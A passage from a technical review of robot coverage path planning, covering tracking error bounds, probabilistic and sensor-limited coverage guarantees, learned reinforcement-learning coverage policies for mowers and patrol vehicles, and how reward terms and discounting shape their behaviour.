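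A valid tube can still be too wide to be useful. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) describes a robot whose tube is too wide to pass between two obstacles. In an aircraft example from *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023), one method's tube was so wide that the goal counted as unsafe.

For a mower, the size of the bound matters more than the computing limits. The two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate make five variables, which even the grid method can handle overnight.

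### Narrower lanes and a strip along every wall

Suppose the robot has a coverage radius r, and its centre is never more than e from the planned path. A point on the lawn is certain to be covered only if it lies within r − e of the path, since the robot may be off by e in the direction away from the point. Neighbouring lanes can therefore be at most 2(r − e) apart, instead of 2r. With r = 15 cm and e = 3 cm, the spacing falls from 30 cm to 24 cm, and the robot has to drive 25% more lanes.

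Near a wall, the bound reduces the area the mower is certain to cover. Suppose the mower's body also has radius r. To be sure of not touching the wall, it must plan to keep its centre r + e away. It is then certain to cover only the ground within r − e of that path, so a strip 2e wide along the wall may go uncut. The error counts twice because the planner must allow for drift towards the wall to avoid contact, and for drift away from it to guarantee coverage.

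With e = 3 cm, the strip is 6 cm wide. In a 5 m by 5 m room, it takes up 1 − (4.88/5)², or about 4.7% of the floor. To guarantee 99% coverage, e would have to be about 6 mm. The table gives the strip's share of the floor for other bounds. It leaves out the corners, which add less than 0.1%.

| Error bound e | Widest lane spacing | Extra lanes | Strip along each wall | Share of a 5 × 5 m room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
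| 0.6 cm | 28.8 cm | 4% | 1.2 cm | 1.0% |
| 1 cm | 28 cm | 7% | 2 cm | 1.6% |
| 3 cm | 24 cm | 25% | 6 cm | 4.7% |
| 5 cm | 20 cm | 50% | 10 cm | 7.8% |
| 7.5 cm | 15 cm | 100% | 15 cm | 11.6% |

The method used to compute a bound can therefore determine whether the guarantee is useful. For a mower of this size, a bound of 0.1 metres would put the lanes 10 cm apart and triple their number. A bound of 0.3 metres would guarantee nothing, because the robot could miss a point directly on its planned path.

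A robot that knows its position accurately can reduce the bound's effect in open space by spacing its lanes 30 cm apart, recording which slivers it missed, and going back for them. As long as e is smaller than r, a pass aimed at an uncovered point is certain to cover it, so the count of uncovered cells still falls to zero and the bound only adds time. Going back does not help at the wall, because the planner is not allowed to send the robot any closer, so safety and completeness conflict there even if the planner is perfect.

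The error bound reduces coverage more at gaps between obstacles. A robot with a radius r of 15 cm fits through any gap wider than 30 cm, but with an error bound e of 3 cm, it needs 2(r + e), or 36 cm, to be certain of avoiding a collision. If the only way to the back garden is 33 cm wide, the planner has to treat it as closed, and the robot leaves the whole garden uncovered rather than just a strip.

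Slowing the robot down is one way to shrink the strip. In the one-dimensional example, the robot moves at 0.23 metres per second and slips 3 cm per second, about 13% of its speed. If slip is proportional to speed, a robot moving at a fifth of that speed slips 6 mm per second and the bound is 6 mm, which is what 99% coverage of the room requires. One lap along the walls would then take about seven minutes instead of less than a minute and a half. This works only if the position error M is negligible compared with 6 mm, which is demanding for a domestic robot.

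A tool that extends past the body also helps. If the body has radius b and the tool reaches out to r, the strip is b + 2e − r wide, and it disappears once the tool extends 2e past the body. With e = 3 cm, a cleaner whose soft side brush extends 6 cm past its body could cover the floor up to the wall, as long as the brush may touch the wall. A search drone whose camera covers a radius of 5 metres has no such strip in open surroundings. With the quadrotor's bound of 0.9 metres, it would need only about 22% more lanes.

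### When the error has no bound

These calculations require a largest possible disturbance. Engineers often model sensor noise as Gaussian instead, which makes very large errors rare but still possible. In that case, there is no finite tracking error bound and no guarantee that the robot covers everything by a given time.

Das, Becker and Bretl, in *Probably Approximately Correct Coverage for Robots with Uncertainty*, proposed a weaker target for this situation. It allows the robot to miss a fraction m of the area, and to fail even at that with probability δ:

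P(C ≥ 1 − m) ≥ 1 − δ,

where C is the fraction covered. A painting robot that must leave no gaps has m = 0. For mine clearance, a United Nations standard from 1996 required checking 99.6% of an area, which corresponds to m = 0.004. Policies then compete on how much time they need to meet the target.

Theory gives the average coverage for simple cases. A robot moving at random with speed v over an area A covers an expected fraction 1 − exp(−2rvt/A) by time t. This is 63% at the nominal time, which is the time a perfect robot would need with no overlap. For back-and-forth lanes with Gaussian errors, the expected uncovered fraction is the product of each lane's probability of missing a point, averaged over all points. As the errors grow large compared with the tool's width, the expected coverage approaches that of random motion over the same time. No comparable formula exists for the full distribution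 of C for lanes, so Das and colleagues estimated it by simulation.

Das and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each policy, using a robot with a coverage radius of 15 cm and a top speed of 0.5 metres per second in an empty rectangle of 400 square metres. The robot's position sensor had errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, similar to poor satellite positioning, and its motion had errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm per step. After filtering, its position estimate was off by about 31 cm, more than the full width of the tool. The lanes were 15 cm apart, half the usual spacing, and ran 60 cm past the edges of the rectangle.

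In a simulation of an 80 by 5 metre field, the robot had four times the nominal time to reach 97.5% coverage. The probability of missing that target was 0.01 with lanes across the short side, 0.36 with lanes along the long side, and 0.59 with random motion. Changing the direction of the lanes therefore made more difference than replacing long lanes with random motion. This conflicts with the usual advice to mow lengthwise, which saves turns. However, the simulated robot could change direction instantly, so the comparison leaves out the time that the many extra turns of the short lanes would take.

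In a field of 40 by 10 metres, random motion did best at half and at one and a half times the nominal time. A robot following lanes at half spacing needs twice the nominal time for one sweep, so at those times it had not yet reached the far end. By two and a half times the nominal time, the lanes did better for most coverage targets, unless the position sensor was off by as much as 10 metres. These results are probabilities estimated from simulated runs. They hold for the assumed noise and do not rule out a bad run.

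### A compass, a bumper and a map

Lewis, Feshbach and O'Kane, in *Guaranteed Coverage with a Blind Unreliable Robot*, kept the worst-case approach and asked how much a robot with almost no sensors could be certain to cover. Their robot is a disc of radius ρ with a map, a contact sensor and an inaccurate compass. A plan is a list of headings. The robot turns to each heading in order, with an error of at most θ, and drives straight until it hits a wall. It cannot measure how far it has driven.

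The planner tracks the robot's possible positions, which form a segment along a wall because every move ends at one. It uses only "safe" moves, after which the possible positions again form a segment of a single wall. The two extreme paths, one from each end of the segment with the heading error at its limit, enclose all other possible paths.

The first theorem identifies the ground that one such move is certain to cover. Along each extreme path, the disc would sweep out a rectangle with a semicircle at each end. The overlap of these two shapes is certain to be covered, because any point within ρ of both extreme paths is also within ρ of every path between them. There is therefore no need to check the infinitely many heading errors one by one. The region for a whole plan is the union of these overlaps.

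The second theorem shows where every plan must fail. A heading error moves the robot further sideways the further it drives, so the two shapes eventually separate. As a result, no plan can guarantee a point whose distance from the nearest wall is more than

ρ × (1 + 1/tan θ).

For a robot with a 15 cm radius, this limit is about 17 metres with a compass error of half a degree, 8.7 metres with 1 degree, and 2.1 metres with 4.5 degrees. The centre of a 5 by 5 metre room is 2.5 metres from the walls, so with a 4.5 degree error no list of headings can guarantee that the robot covers the centre.

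To build a plan, the method divides the walls into overlapping segments and links two segments whenever a safe move leads from one to the other. It then looks for round trips from the start that cover new segments. Each trip must return to the start because a robot that cannot get back may be stuck in one part of the map.

Lewis and colleagues tested this in simulation on four maps, with compass errors from 0.5 to 4.5 degrees. With errors up to 1 degree, the plans were guaranteed to cover close to 100% of every map except one with a large open middle, where they lost large sections once the error exceeded half a degree. On a cave-like map, the robot lost the more open parts beyond 2 degrees but could still navigate most of the area until the error reached 4 degrees. On a simple map with two large obstacles, it was stuck in its starting corner at 3 degrees. The method does not try to keep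 the paths short.

These regions are guaranteed for every sequence of heading errors within the limit, unlike the probabilities that Das and colleagues estimated. The guarantee depends on the robot touching walls, because each contact puts a new limit on where it can be, so the robot gives up collision avoidance completely. It leaves gaps in the middle of large rooms, whereas a mower that must never touch anything leaves them along the edges.

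## How a coverage policy is learned and how well it does

A tracking error bound requires a planned path, which an end-to-end policy doesn't have. The best-documented end-to-end policy for coverage is the one Jonnarth and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Jonnarth works at both Linköping University and Husqvarna, which makes robotic mowers.

### Maps in, speeds out

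Every half second, the network receives the latest lidar distances (24 for the mower) and twelve small maps. The maps are of three kinds: the coverage map, a map of detected obstacles, and a frontier map, which marks uncovered free ground bordering covered ground. Each kind comes at four scales. Every map is 32 by 32 cells, with the robot in the centre and facing up. The finest scale spans 1.2 metres in cells of 3.75 cm, and each further scale is four times as wide as the last, up to 76.8 metres.

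Using several scales keeps the input small. A single map 76.8 metres wide at the finest resolution would have more than four million cells, compared with 4,096 for the four scales together. Even with a single map only 19.2 metres wide, a training step took 2.5 seconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for the four scales.

The coarse scales lose detail, though. A cell of the coarsest map is 2.4 metres wide, and if half of it is uncovered, that half could be long grass or a shed. The frontier map shows which it is, because it marks a coarse cell as frontier if the cell contains even one frontier point. In tests by Jonnarth and colleagues, the mower covered 97.8% of the ground in 1,500 seconds with frontier maps and 72.6% without them.

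A frontier map contains much the same information as the list a planner like C* works from, but the network has no rule that keeps sending the robot to the frontier until none is left. The map is one of several inputs, and only training makes the network likely to steer the robot there.

The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters over each map to detect local patterns such as an edge or a gap. It uses separate filters for each scale because the same cell position corresponds to a different place at each scale. Further layers combine the results with the lidar distances and output the forward and turning speeds. A decision for the mower, including map updates, takes 5 milliseconds on a computer with a graphics processor and 14 on an old laptop without one.

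Many learned coverage policies output grid moves instead. The farm robot in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy-Aware Coverage Path Planning for Precision Agriculture* (2026), for example, chooses among four actions at each step. Jonnarth and colleagues rejected grid moves because a grid leaves out most of the paths a robot could drive and may include paths that a real robot can't follow. A policy that outputs speeds lets the mower follow a curved flowerbed or round off a turn. If the mower stops to make a right-angle turn, the turn takes 1.6 seconds at its top turning speed, and it could have mown another 41 cm in that time.

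Letting the robot choose continuous speeds makes proofs harder. On a grid, each move takes the robot to one of a few known cells, so a proof can rely on counting cells. With continuous speeds, a half-second step may cover only a sliver of new ground or none, and a proof has to account for infinitely many possible steps.

### Training by trial and error

The training method, soft actor-critic, adjusts two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q, the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. Leaving out some technical details, training repeats this loop:

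1. The simulated robot drives for one step. The program stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation in a memory that holds 500,000 steps.
2. The program draws 256 stored steps at random.
3. It adjusts the critic so that the estimate for each of these steps moves closer to the reward received plus 0.99 times the estimate for the step that followed.
4. It adjusts the actor to favour actions with a high value of Q + α × H. Here H is the entropy of the actor's output, a measure of how random its actions are, and α sets how much that randomness is worth.

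The entropy term keeps the robot trying alternatives. For each of the two speeds, the actor outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the program draws the speed at random from the distribution they define.

Jonnarth and colleagues trained for 8 million iterations, which took 100 to 150 hours on one graphics processor. In later work on real robots, they estimated that training from scratch on a physical machine would take weeks to months and need human intervention. No step in the training loop compares the actor with a specification. The critic learns only from situations the robot has encountered, and training ends after a fixed number of iterations, regardless of the remaining error.

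Training follows a curriculum of eight levels, because an untrained policy would rarely cover enough of a complicated map to learn much. The mower starts on the simplest maps with a goal of 90% coverage and moves up once it reaches the goal on every map in its level. By level six the goal is 99%. At level eight, half the runs use randomly generated maps, which stop the policy from just memorising the fixed ones.

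The random mowing maps are squares with sides of 2.4 to 7.5 metres. Most contain a floor plan of equal rooms with doors 0.6 to 1.2 metres wide, or scattered round obstacles, or both. The generator leaves gaps of at least 0.6 metres, twice the robot's width, around each round obstacle so that the robot can reach all the free ground. Any claim about the policy's performance on "random maps" therefore applies only to maps without narrow gaps.

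### Results in simulation

Jonnarth and colleagues tested the policy on maps it had not trained on, six for exploration and six for mowing. They measured T90 and T99, the times to reach 90% and 99% coverage. The table lists the sum of these times over the six maps for each task. Its last column gives the share of the total time that each method spent going from 90% to 99%.

| Task | Method | T90 | T99 | Time spent after 90% |
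|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Learned policy | 556 s | 1,061 s | 48% |
| Exploration | Random-tree frontier planner | 1,048 s | 1,523 s | 31% |
| Exploration | Potential-field frontier planner | 967 s | 1,559 s | 38% |
| Exploration | Nearest-frontier planner | 1,054 s | 1,662 s | 37% |
| Exploration | Active Neural SLAM | 1,781 s | 2,228 s | 20% |
| Mowing | Spiral planner, with map | 229 min | 270 min | 15% |
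| Mowing | Travelling-salesman planner, with map | 325 min | 361 min | 10% |
| Mowing | Learned policy | 310 min | 409 min | 24% |
| Mowing | Travelling-salesman planner, no map | 448 min | 498 min | 10% |

In exploration, the learned policy was fastest on all six maps and needed 30% less time in total than the best of the other methods. Three of the other four are classical planners that repeatedly choose a point on the frontier and drive the robot to it. The fourth, Active Neural SLAM, also uses reinforcement learning, but only to pick a distant goal, and it was the slowest of the five. Learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result, which Jonnarth and colleagues attribute to the policy's direct control of the robot's speeds.

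The mowing result is harder to interpret. The learned mower beat the travelling-salesman planner without a map on all six lawns and saved 18% of the time overall. But that planner is handicapped by having to visit the centres of square cells, which must be small enough for a round tool at the centre to cover the whole square. With a 15 cm tool radius, the cells are 21 cm wide, so the planner's lanes are 21 cm apart where 30 cm would do. On open ground this adds about 41% to the distance, more than enough to account for the learned policy's lead. Jonnarth and colleagues also name the grid, along with poor replanning, as a likely cause of the planner's slowness.

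The spiral planner, which follows the edge of the uncovered ground in a spiral and backtracks when it gets stuck, would have been a stronger baseline. Jonnarth and colleagues treat it as an offline method and gave it the map, so they did not expect to beat it. The learned mower took 51% longer. But the survey by Shen and colleagues lists the spiral planner as an online method. A fairer test would have used a spiral planner that had to map the lawn as it went, or C* or TRACE, which both appeared later.

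The last column of the table also shows that the learned policy slows down as it nears full coverage. A robot that covered ground at an even rate would spend 9% of its time going from 90% to 99% coverage. The travelling-salesman planners come close to that, while the learned mower spends 24%. In exploration, the slowdown is concentrated on two maps. On one of them, Corner, the robot reached 90% in 80 seconds and needed another 211 seconds for the next 9%.

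Blake and Schubert (2026), in *Hyperbolic Maps and Objective Preserving Rewards for Learning Coverage Paths*, report that learned policies commonly take inefficient paths as they approach high coverage. They replace the stack of maps with a single image, distorted so that it holds both the surroundings and the robot's history. They add "wall-gliding", a low-level control mechanism for driving along obstacles, and change the reward. They report better coverage, shorter runs and fewer turns than current methods.

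Speed also has to be weighed against collisions. The mower had a contact every 150 to 250 seconds, or roughly 100 to 160 in the 409 minutes it needed for the six lawns. The exploration agent, which can keep its distance from obstacles, had one every 100 to 1,000 seconds, or between one and eleven over the six exploration maps. A collision-avoidance guarantee would rule out all of these contacts, even glancing ones.

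### Single-visit tours at sea

A big advantage of grid moves over speeds is that software can list all the possible moves and forbid the bad ones. *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (Sepúlveda and Ruz, 2026) uses this to plan patrols over irregular areas of sea with islands and exclusion zones. It divides the known area into 28 to 46 hexagons, each small enough for the ship's or drone's sensor to cover from the centre. The vehicle must leave its base, visit every hexagon exactly once and return.

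The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it builds the tour one hexagon at a time. A mask sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero, so whatever the network has learned, the vehicle cannot jump to a non-adjacent hexagon, enter any hexagon twice, or return to base early. The mask can't prevent dead ends, where part of the area is still uncovered but the vehicle has no unvisited neighbouring hexagon to move to.

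There is no critic in this training method, called group-relative policy optimisation. For each map, the program samples 16 tours from the current policy and computes the total reward R of each. It then scores every tour against the others on the same map:

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the 16 tours and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes the moves in tours with a positive score more likely and those in the rest less likely. If fifteen tours fail with the same reward and one succeeds, the successful tour gets a score of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so a single success on a hard map has a strong effect.

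The program also checks after every training move whether the vehicle can still reach all the unvisited hexagons and the base. If it can't, the run ends immediately with a penalty, so the penalty comes soon after the move that caused the problem. In a shorter training experiment, the success rate was 98.1% with this check and 24.8% without it.

Sepúlveda and Ruz tested the policy on 1,000 unseen maps, each confirmed by exhaustive search to have at least one valid tour. Taking the most probable move at every step gave a valid tour on 95.7% of the maps. Sampling 16 tours and keeping the best raised this to 98.6%. With a final step that shortens the tour by reversing parts of it, the success rate was 99.1% and planning took 32 milliseconds. The shortening step works only on tours that are already valid, so it can't have caused the last increase, which may come from a different random draw.

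The best simple rule for the same task, Warnsdorff's rule, succeeded on 46.0% of the maps. It always moves to the neighbour with the fewest unvisited neighbours of its own. The learned policy's large lead over this rule applies only to the single-visit task. The other twelve simple methods in the comparison may cross a hexagon twice, and all twelve covered every hexagon on every map. The learned policy's coverage was lower, at 99.1%, but its routes were shorter. Back-and-forth sweeps were 15% longer, and a depth-first search with backtracking was about 8% longer, though it took less than a millisecond to plan.

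Exact solvers produced even better tours. One solver, given up to 300 seconds per map, found a valid tour on all 1,000 maps and proved 35.5% of those tours optimal. The policy's tours were within 0.6% of the solver's in length but had more turns, averaging 34 compared with 30. The solver took 229 seconds per map, about 7,000 times as long as the policy. A vessel that must replan every few seconds needs the policy, but one that plans its patrol in port can wait four minutes for the solver. Training the policy took about 440 hours on a graphics processor. Sepúlveda and Ruz calculate that using the policy instead of the solver saves that much computing time after about 6,900 maps.

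All nine failures had the same cause. An island or narrow passage split the area into parts joined by a bridge one or two hexagons wide, and the policy visited all of the bridge's hexagons before it had covered both sides. Such failures are easy to catch because the whole tour is planned before the vehicle leaves, so a program can check it hexagon by hexagon and call a simple backtracking planner if any are missing. The mower in an unmapped garden has no finished tour to check, since its path depends on obstacles it has not yet found.

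These figures come from one training run on synthetic maps. The grids also have far fewer cells than a lawn, which has thousands of mower-sized cells. Sepúlveda and Ruz leave grids of more than 100 cells to future work.

### Drones, tractors and teams

A mask is exact only when software can test every move. In *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) study the harder case of an aeroplane that can't stop or turn sharply. Their policy chooses the next stretch of a smooth curve for an autopilot to follow. They construct the curves so that position, velocity and curvature never jump. To keep the aeroplane out of no-fly zones and within its maximum roll angle, one network first learns to generate feasible curves, and another then learns to choose among them. Theile and colleagues state that the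 policy is not guaranteed to satisfy these constraints, because the first network is learned from an approximate model. They also assume that the autopilot follows each feasible curve perfectly, so they don't account for tracking error.

Another option is to plan the path with a classical algorithm and learn only the controller that follows it. *Sistema de navegación de cobertura para vehículos no holonómicos* (2025) does this for outdoor vehicles that cannot move sideways. In a simple simulated scene, six classical planners generated the paths, and either a learned controller or a standard one followed them. For most planners, coverage was similar with either controller, but the standard one took 2.4 to 4.7 times as long. With paths from boustrophedon decomposition, which in theory gives complete coverage, the vehicle covered only 90% of the area under the learned controller and 85% under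 the standard one.

Multi-robot systems often use a learned policy to decide where each robot goes. In *Dual-Attention Heterogeneous GNN for Multi-robot Collaborative Area Search via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy gives each robot a distant goal, and a planner finds a collision-free path to it. *Hilbert-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multi-Robot Coverage and Exploration* (Gurunathan and Gangopadhyay, 2026) instead guides the learning with Hilbert curves, which pass through every cell of a square grid. In their survey, Shen and colleagues recommend combining learned decisions with formal planning.

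One multi-robot method does come with a theorem. In *Online Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning in Dynamic Environments Through Pheromone-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Champagnie, Chen and colleagues train robots that leave a fading digital pheromone on each cell they visit. Each robot chooses its next move from the pheromone levels next to it, without memory or messages from other robots. The reward is the increase in the pheromone's entropy, which is high when the robots have spread it evenly over many cells. The theorem is that n robots can reach an entropy of at most log(nt) after t steps. This is because they can have visited at most nt cells by then, and entropy over k cells is highest, at log k, when every cell has the same amount of pheromone.

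This is a limit on how well any policy can do, and it doesn't bound how badly the learned one might do. The learned policy can still be scored against it, with 1 meaning that it matches the limit at every step. On a 16 by 16 grid with 16 robots, the policy scored 0.88 on average. The score was still 0.85 with obstacles on 20% of the cells, but fell to 0.23 at 50%, when many robots and cells were walled in.

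With four robots on a 32 by 32 grid, the score over 500 steps was only 0.61. Part of this drop comes from measuring coverage against a limit that keeps rising after step 256, when four robots could already have visited all 1,024 cells. Champagnie and colleagues also point to a real flaw, which is that a robot may revisit a nearby cell once its pheromone has faded instead of travelling to distant uncovered ground. This fading violates the classical completeness argument's condition that covered cells stay covered.

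Learned policies can also do worse on maps larger than those they were trained on. In *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments* (2025), teams trained on 10 by 10 maps to search for and capture targets succeeded in every test at that size, 98% of tests on 15 by 15 maps, and 54% on 20 by 20 maps. A hand-written rule had a 42% success rate on the largest maps, so the learned policy still did better there.

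### The last one per cent

Most of these results are averages over a limited number of runs, and the runs often stop well before full coverage. *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026) uses ten runs for each combination of team size and map difficulty, and ends each run when 80% of the map is explored or after 15 minutes. A policy could therefore get a perfect score while always leaving the same small area unexplored.

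On a known map, one can sometimes calculate expected coverage exactly instead of estimating it from samples. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) does this for learned scouting routes. For each of 107 units, a recursion over the grid, one move at a time, gives the probability that a route reaches a position from which the robot can observe that unit. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of units observed, with no sampling error. But it is an average for one known orchard and a fixed number of moves, so it can't show that any single inspection will be complete.

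None of these papers proves that its learned policy will always finish. For the mower of Jonnarth and colleagues, a proof would have to rule out every situation in which the network keeps steering the robot over cut grass while an uncut patch remains on the frontier map. Their training program ends a run after 1,000 steps, or more than eight minutes, without new ground, a cutoff that a completeness proof would make largely unnecessary. It also ends a run as soon as the robot reaches the coverage goal, which is never above 99%, so the policy has never had a reason to cut the remaining grass, which is more than half a square metre on the largest random lawn.

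## What the reward function asks for and what it leaves out

The owner of a robot mower wants it to cut every reachable patch of grass, hit nothing, and finish reasonably soon. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to combine these goals into a single number, the reward, for every half-second step. This means deciding how many points to give for a square metre of cut grass and how many to deduct for a broken flowerpot. A policy that earns the most points may still not do what the owner wants.

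### Four terms

Jonnarth and colleagues add up four terms at each step:

- Area: the newly covered ground, divided by the most the robot could cover in one step. For the mower, that maximum is a strip 30 cm wide and 13 cm long, or 0.039 square metres. This term is never more than 1.
- Variation: the decrease in the total variation of the coverage map, divided by the largest possible increase in one step.
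- Collision: −10 each time the robot hits an obstacle.
- Time: −0.1 for every step.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring cells of a map. Each cell of the coverage map is either covered or not, so the map's total variation is roughly the length of the edge between covered and uncovered ground. The variation term is negative when a step lengthens that edge and positive when a step shortens it. When the robot drives a lane through untouched grass at top speed, each step adds 13 cm of edge on each side, which makes the term −1.

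The table shows the mower's reward for one step at top speed, with and without the variation term. The last two columns include the time penalty.

| What the mower does | Area | Variation | Total without variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mows a lane far from any mown ground | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Mows a lane 4 cm away from the last one | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
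| Mows a lane that just meets the last one | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mows a lane that overlaps the last one by 4 cm | 0.87 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mows a leftover 4 cm strip between two lanes | 0.13 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

Without the variation term, a lane that leaves a gap earns more reward than a lane that overlaps. The leftover strip earns almost no reward per step, and a negative reward if it is under 3 cm wide, so the robot has little reason to go back for it. In experiments by Jonnarth and colleagues, the robot did leave small gaps beside ground it had already covered. With the variation term, leaving a gap earns much less than overlapping, and the leftover strip becomes the most rewarding part of the lawn to mow.

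In tests by Jonnarth and colleagues, the variation term raised the mower's coverage after 1,500 seconds from 85.1% to 97.8%. In exploration, where the robot covers wide areas at once and leaves fewer strips, coverage after 1,000 seconds rose only from 91.5% to 93.0%. In their later work on a real mower, they kept the same four terms and described the variation term as necessary.

They also tried a "global" version, which penalizes the robot at every step for the map's total variation, scaled by the square root of the covered area. Adding it lowered coverage to 96.6% for mowing and 89.0% for exploration. This penalty changes so little between steps that it acts much like a constant, so it gives the robot little information about which action was good.

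Jonnarth and colleagues warn that if the variation term outweighs the area term on average, the best policy is to stand still. They set its weight to 1 for mowing, which means the first lane across an open lawn scores no higher than standing still. Later lanes score higher because they run alongside earlier ones and add little new edge. For a whole 5 by 5 metre lawn, the area terms add up to 641 points and the variation terms to about −77, which comes from the 20 metres of edge around the finished lawn. For exploration, they reduced the weight to 0.2.

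Two further reward terms, both applied at the end of a run, made no difference. One was a bonus for reaching the coverage goal, and the other was a penalty if the run ended because the robot had stopped finding new ground. Jonnarth and colleagues think these were too rare to matter alongside rewards given at every step, and that leaving the lawn unfinished already incurs a large time penalty.

The per-step penalty deters standing still less than its undiscounted total suggests. A mower that stands still for the 1,000 steps before the program ends the run loses 100 points. But training maximises the discounted sum of rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, however long the mower stands still. This is the same as the penalty for one collision.

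### The price of a collision

A collision subtracts 10 points, which equals the time penalty for 100 steps (50 seconds) or the area reward for ten steps of fresh lane (1.3 metres of mowing). The reward therefore penalises collisions but does not forbid them. If the mower has a long stretch of fresh lawn ahead, a detour of more than about five seconds lowers its discounted total reward by more than a collision would.

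The trade-off between coverage and contact is sharpest along walls. Driving 4 cm closer to a wall brings another 4 cm of grass within reach and adds 0.13 points per step, which offsets the 10-point penalty for one contact in just under 10 metres. Driving closer therefore increases the total reward unless it causes more than one contact every 10 metres. The simulated mower makes contact only once every 30 to 50 metres, so it gains more from the extra grass than it loses in penalties. The penalty is the same for every obstacle and speed, so brushing a fence loses as many points as driving straight into a cat.

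Other coverage rewards also penalize failures. The farm robot in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy-Aware Coverage Path Planning for Precision Agriculture* earns 1 point for each new cell. After weighting, it loses 2.1 points at each step on which it lacks the energy to reach a charging station, and gains 0.35 otherwise. A step out of range therefore scores 2.45 points less than a step within range, about the reward for two and a half new cells.

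In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a way to test whether a reward function's rewards and penalties are sensible. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and could calculate the total reward for nine reward functions. They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

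Their second test finds the risk at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the total reward of a drive, this happens when the probability p of arriving safely satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes).

Suppose arriving earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing loses 900. Then p, the success rate at which driving and staying parked score equally, is 0.9, so driving scores at least as well as staying parked even if one drive in ten ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision for nine reward functions and compared the results with accident figures for American drivers. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game,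 for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.

The same test applies to the mower's reward. Mowing a fresh lane next to the last one earns 0.9 per step and standing still earns −0.1, a difference of one point. A collision loses 10 points, so mowing scores higher than standing still as long as the mower collides less than once every ten steps, or every 1.3 metres. This threshold does not predict how often the trained mower will collide, since a good policy avoids a collision whenever doing so loses fewer than 10 points.

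A higher collision penalty, an obvious remedy, can make standing still score better than mowing. At 1,000 points per collision, mowing would score better only if the mower drove more than 130 metres between collisions. The trained mower drives 30 to 50, so it would score better by never leaving its charging station, and an untrained one would fall much further short. *Trajectory First* (2025) shows this effect on a simulated robot that has to press a button. With a much larger collision penalty, a standard method for learning a varied set of policies produced only policies that never touched the button.

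Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to address this objection. Training can start from a policy that is already fairly good, or the collision penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the policy improves. The button experiment supports the first suggestion, since a method that began with a search for good trajectories still produced policies that all pressed the button, although their total reward fell too. Neither approach makes collisions impossible, because under any finite penalty a policy can gain expected reward by accepting a small enough chance of a collision to cover enough extra grass.

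### Prices that nobody set

A policy loses no reward for side effects that the reward function leaves out. The mower's reward has no term for noise, battery use, or ruts in wet grass, so a policy can make any of these worse for a tiny gain in speed.

Jonnarth and colleagues chose the weights in their reward function from initial experiments, and the farm robot's designers chose theirs through a sensitivity analysis. Neither group derived the weights from the value of objects such as a flowerpot. Choosing weights by experiment seems to be normal practice. Of the research groups whose driving rewards Knox and colleagues examined, eight described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward tuned in this way may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and situations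 that the designers tried.

Another approach is to learn the weights from human demonstrations by looking for a reward under which they would be good behaviour. This fails when the demonstrations contain too little information about some feature. If every demonstration takes place on a lawn without flowerbeds, the demonstrations fit any penalty for driving over flowers equally well.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this by having the robot detect such features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. The robot then explains in plain language what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that cover the gap. In a simulated tabletop task and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on the same kind of detection, but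 has people choose between behaviours instead of demonstrating them. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, so even a perfect answer only improves the weights and does not rule out any feature absolutely.

### Discounting and the last corner

Like the four reward terms, the discount factor is part of the mower's objective. At the start of a run, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward ten minutes (1,200 steps) away counts for about six millionths of its value, so finishing the last corner hardly affects which first move is best.

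The corner counts for more as its time approaches, so discounting doesn't give the robot a reason to skip it, but it does cause a problem in planning. Suppose the mower leaves a patch behind and needs an extra minute to return to it ten minutes later. Discounted to the present, the penalty for that whole minute is less than a thousandth of the penalty for a single wasted step now. An early choice that strands a patch therefore carries almost no penalty, which may partly explain why the learned mower slows down so much after 90% coverage.

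Distance has a similar effect late in the run. In a garden 75 metres across, a patch on the far side is nearly five minutes away, so its reward is discounted to 0.3% of its full value. If the patch is worth 10 points, the critic has to detect a difference of 0.03 points between going there and staying put, and nothing in the training ensures that it can.

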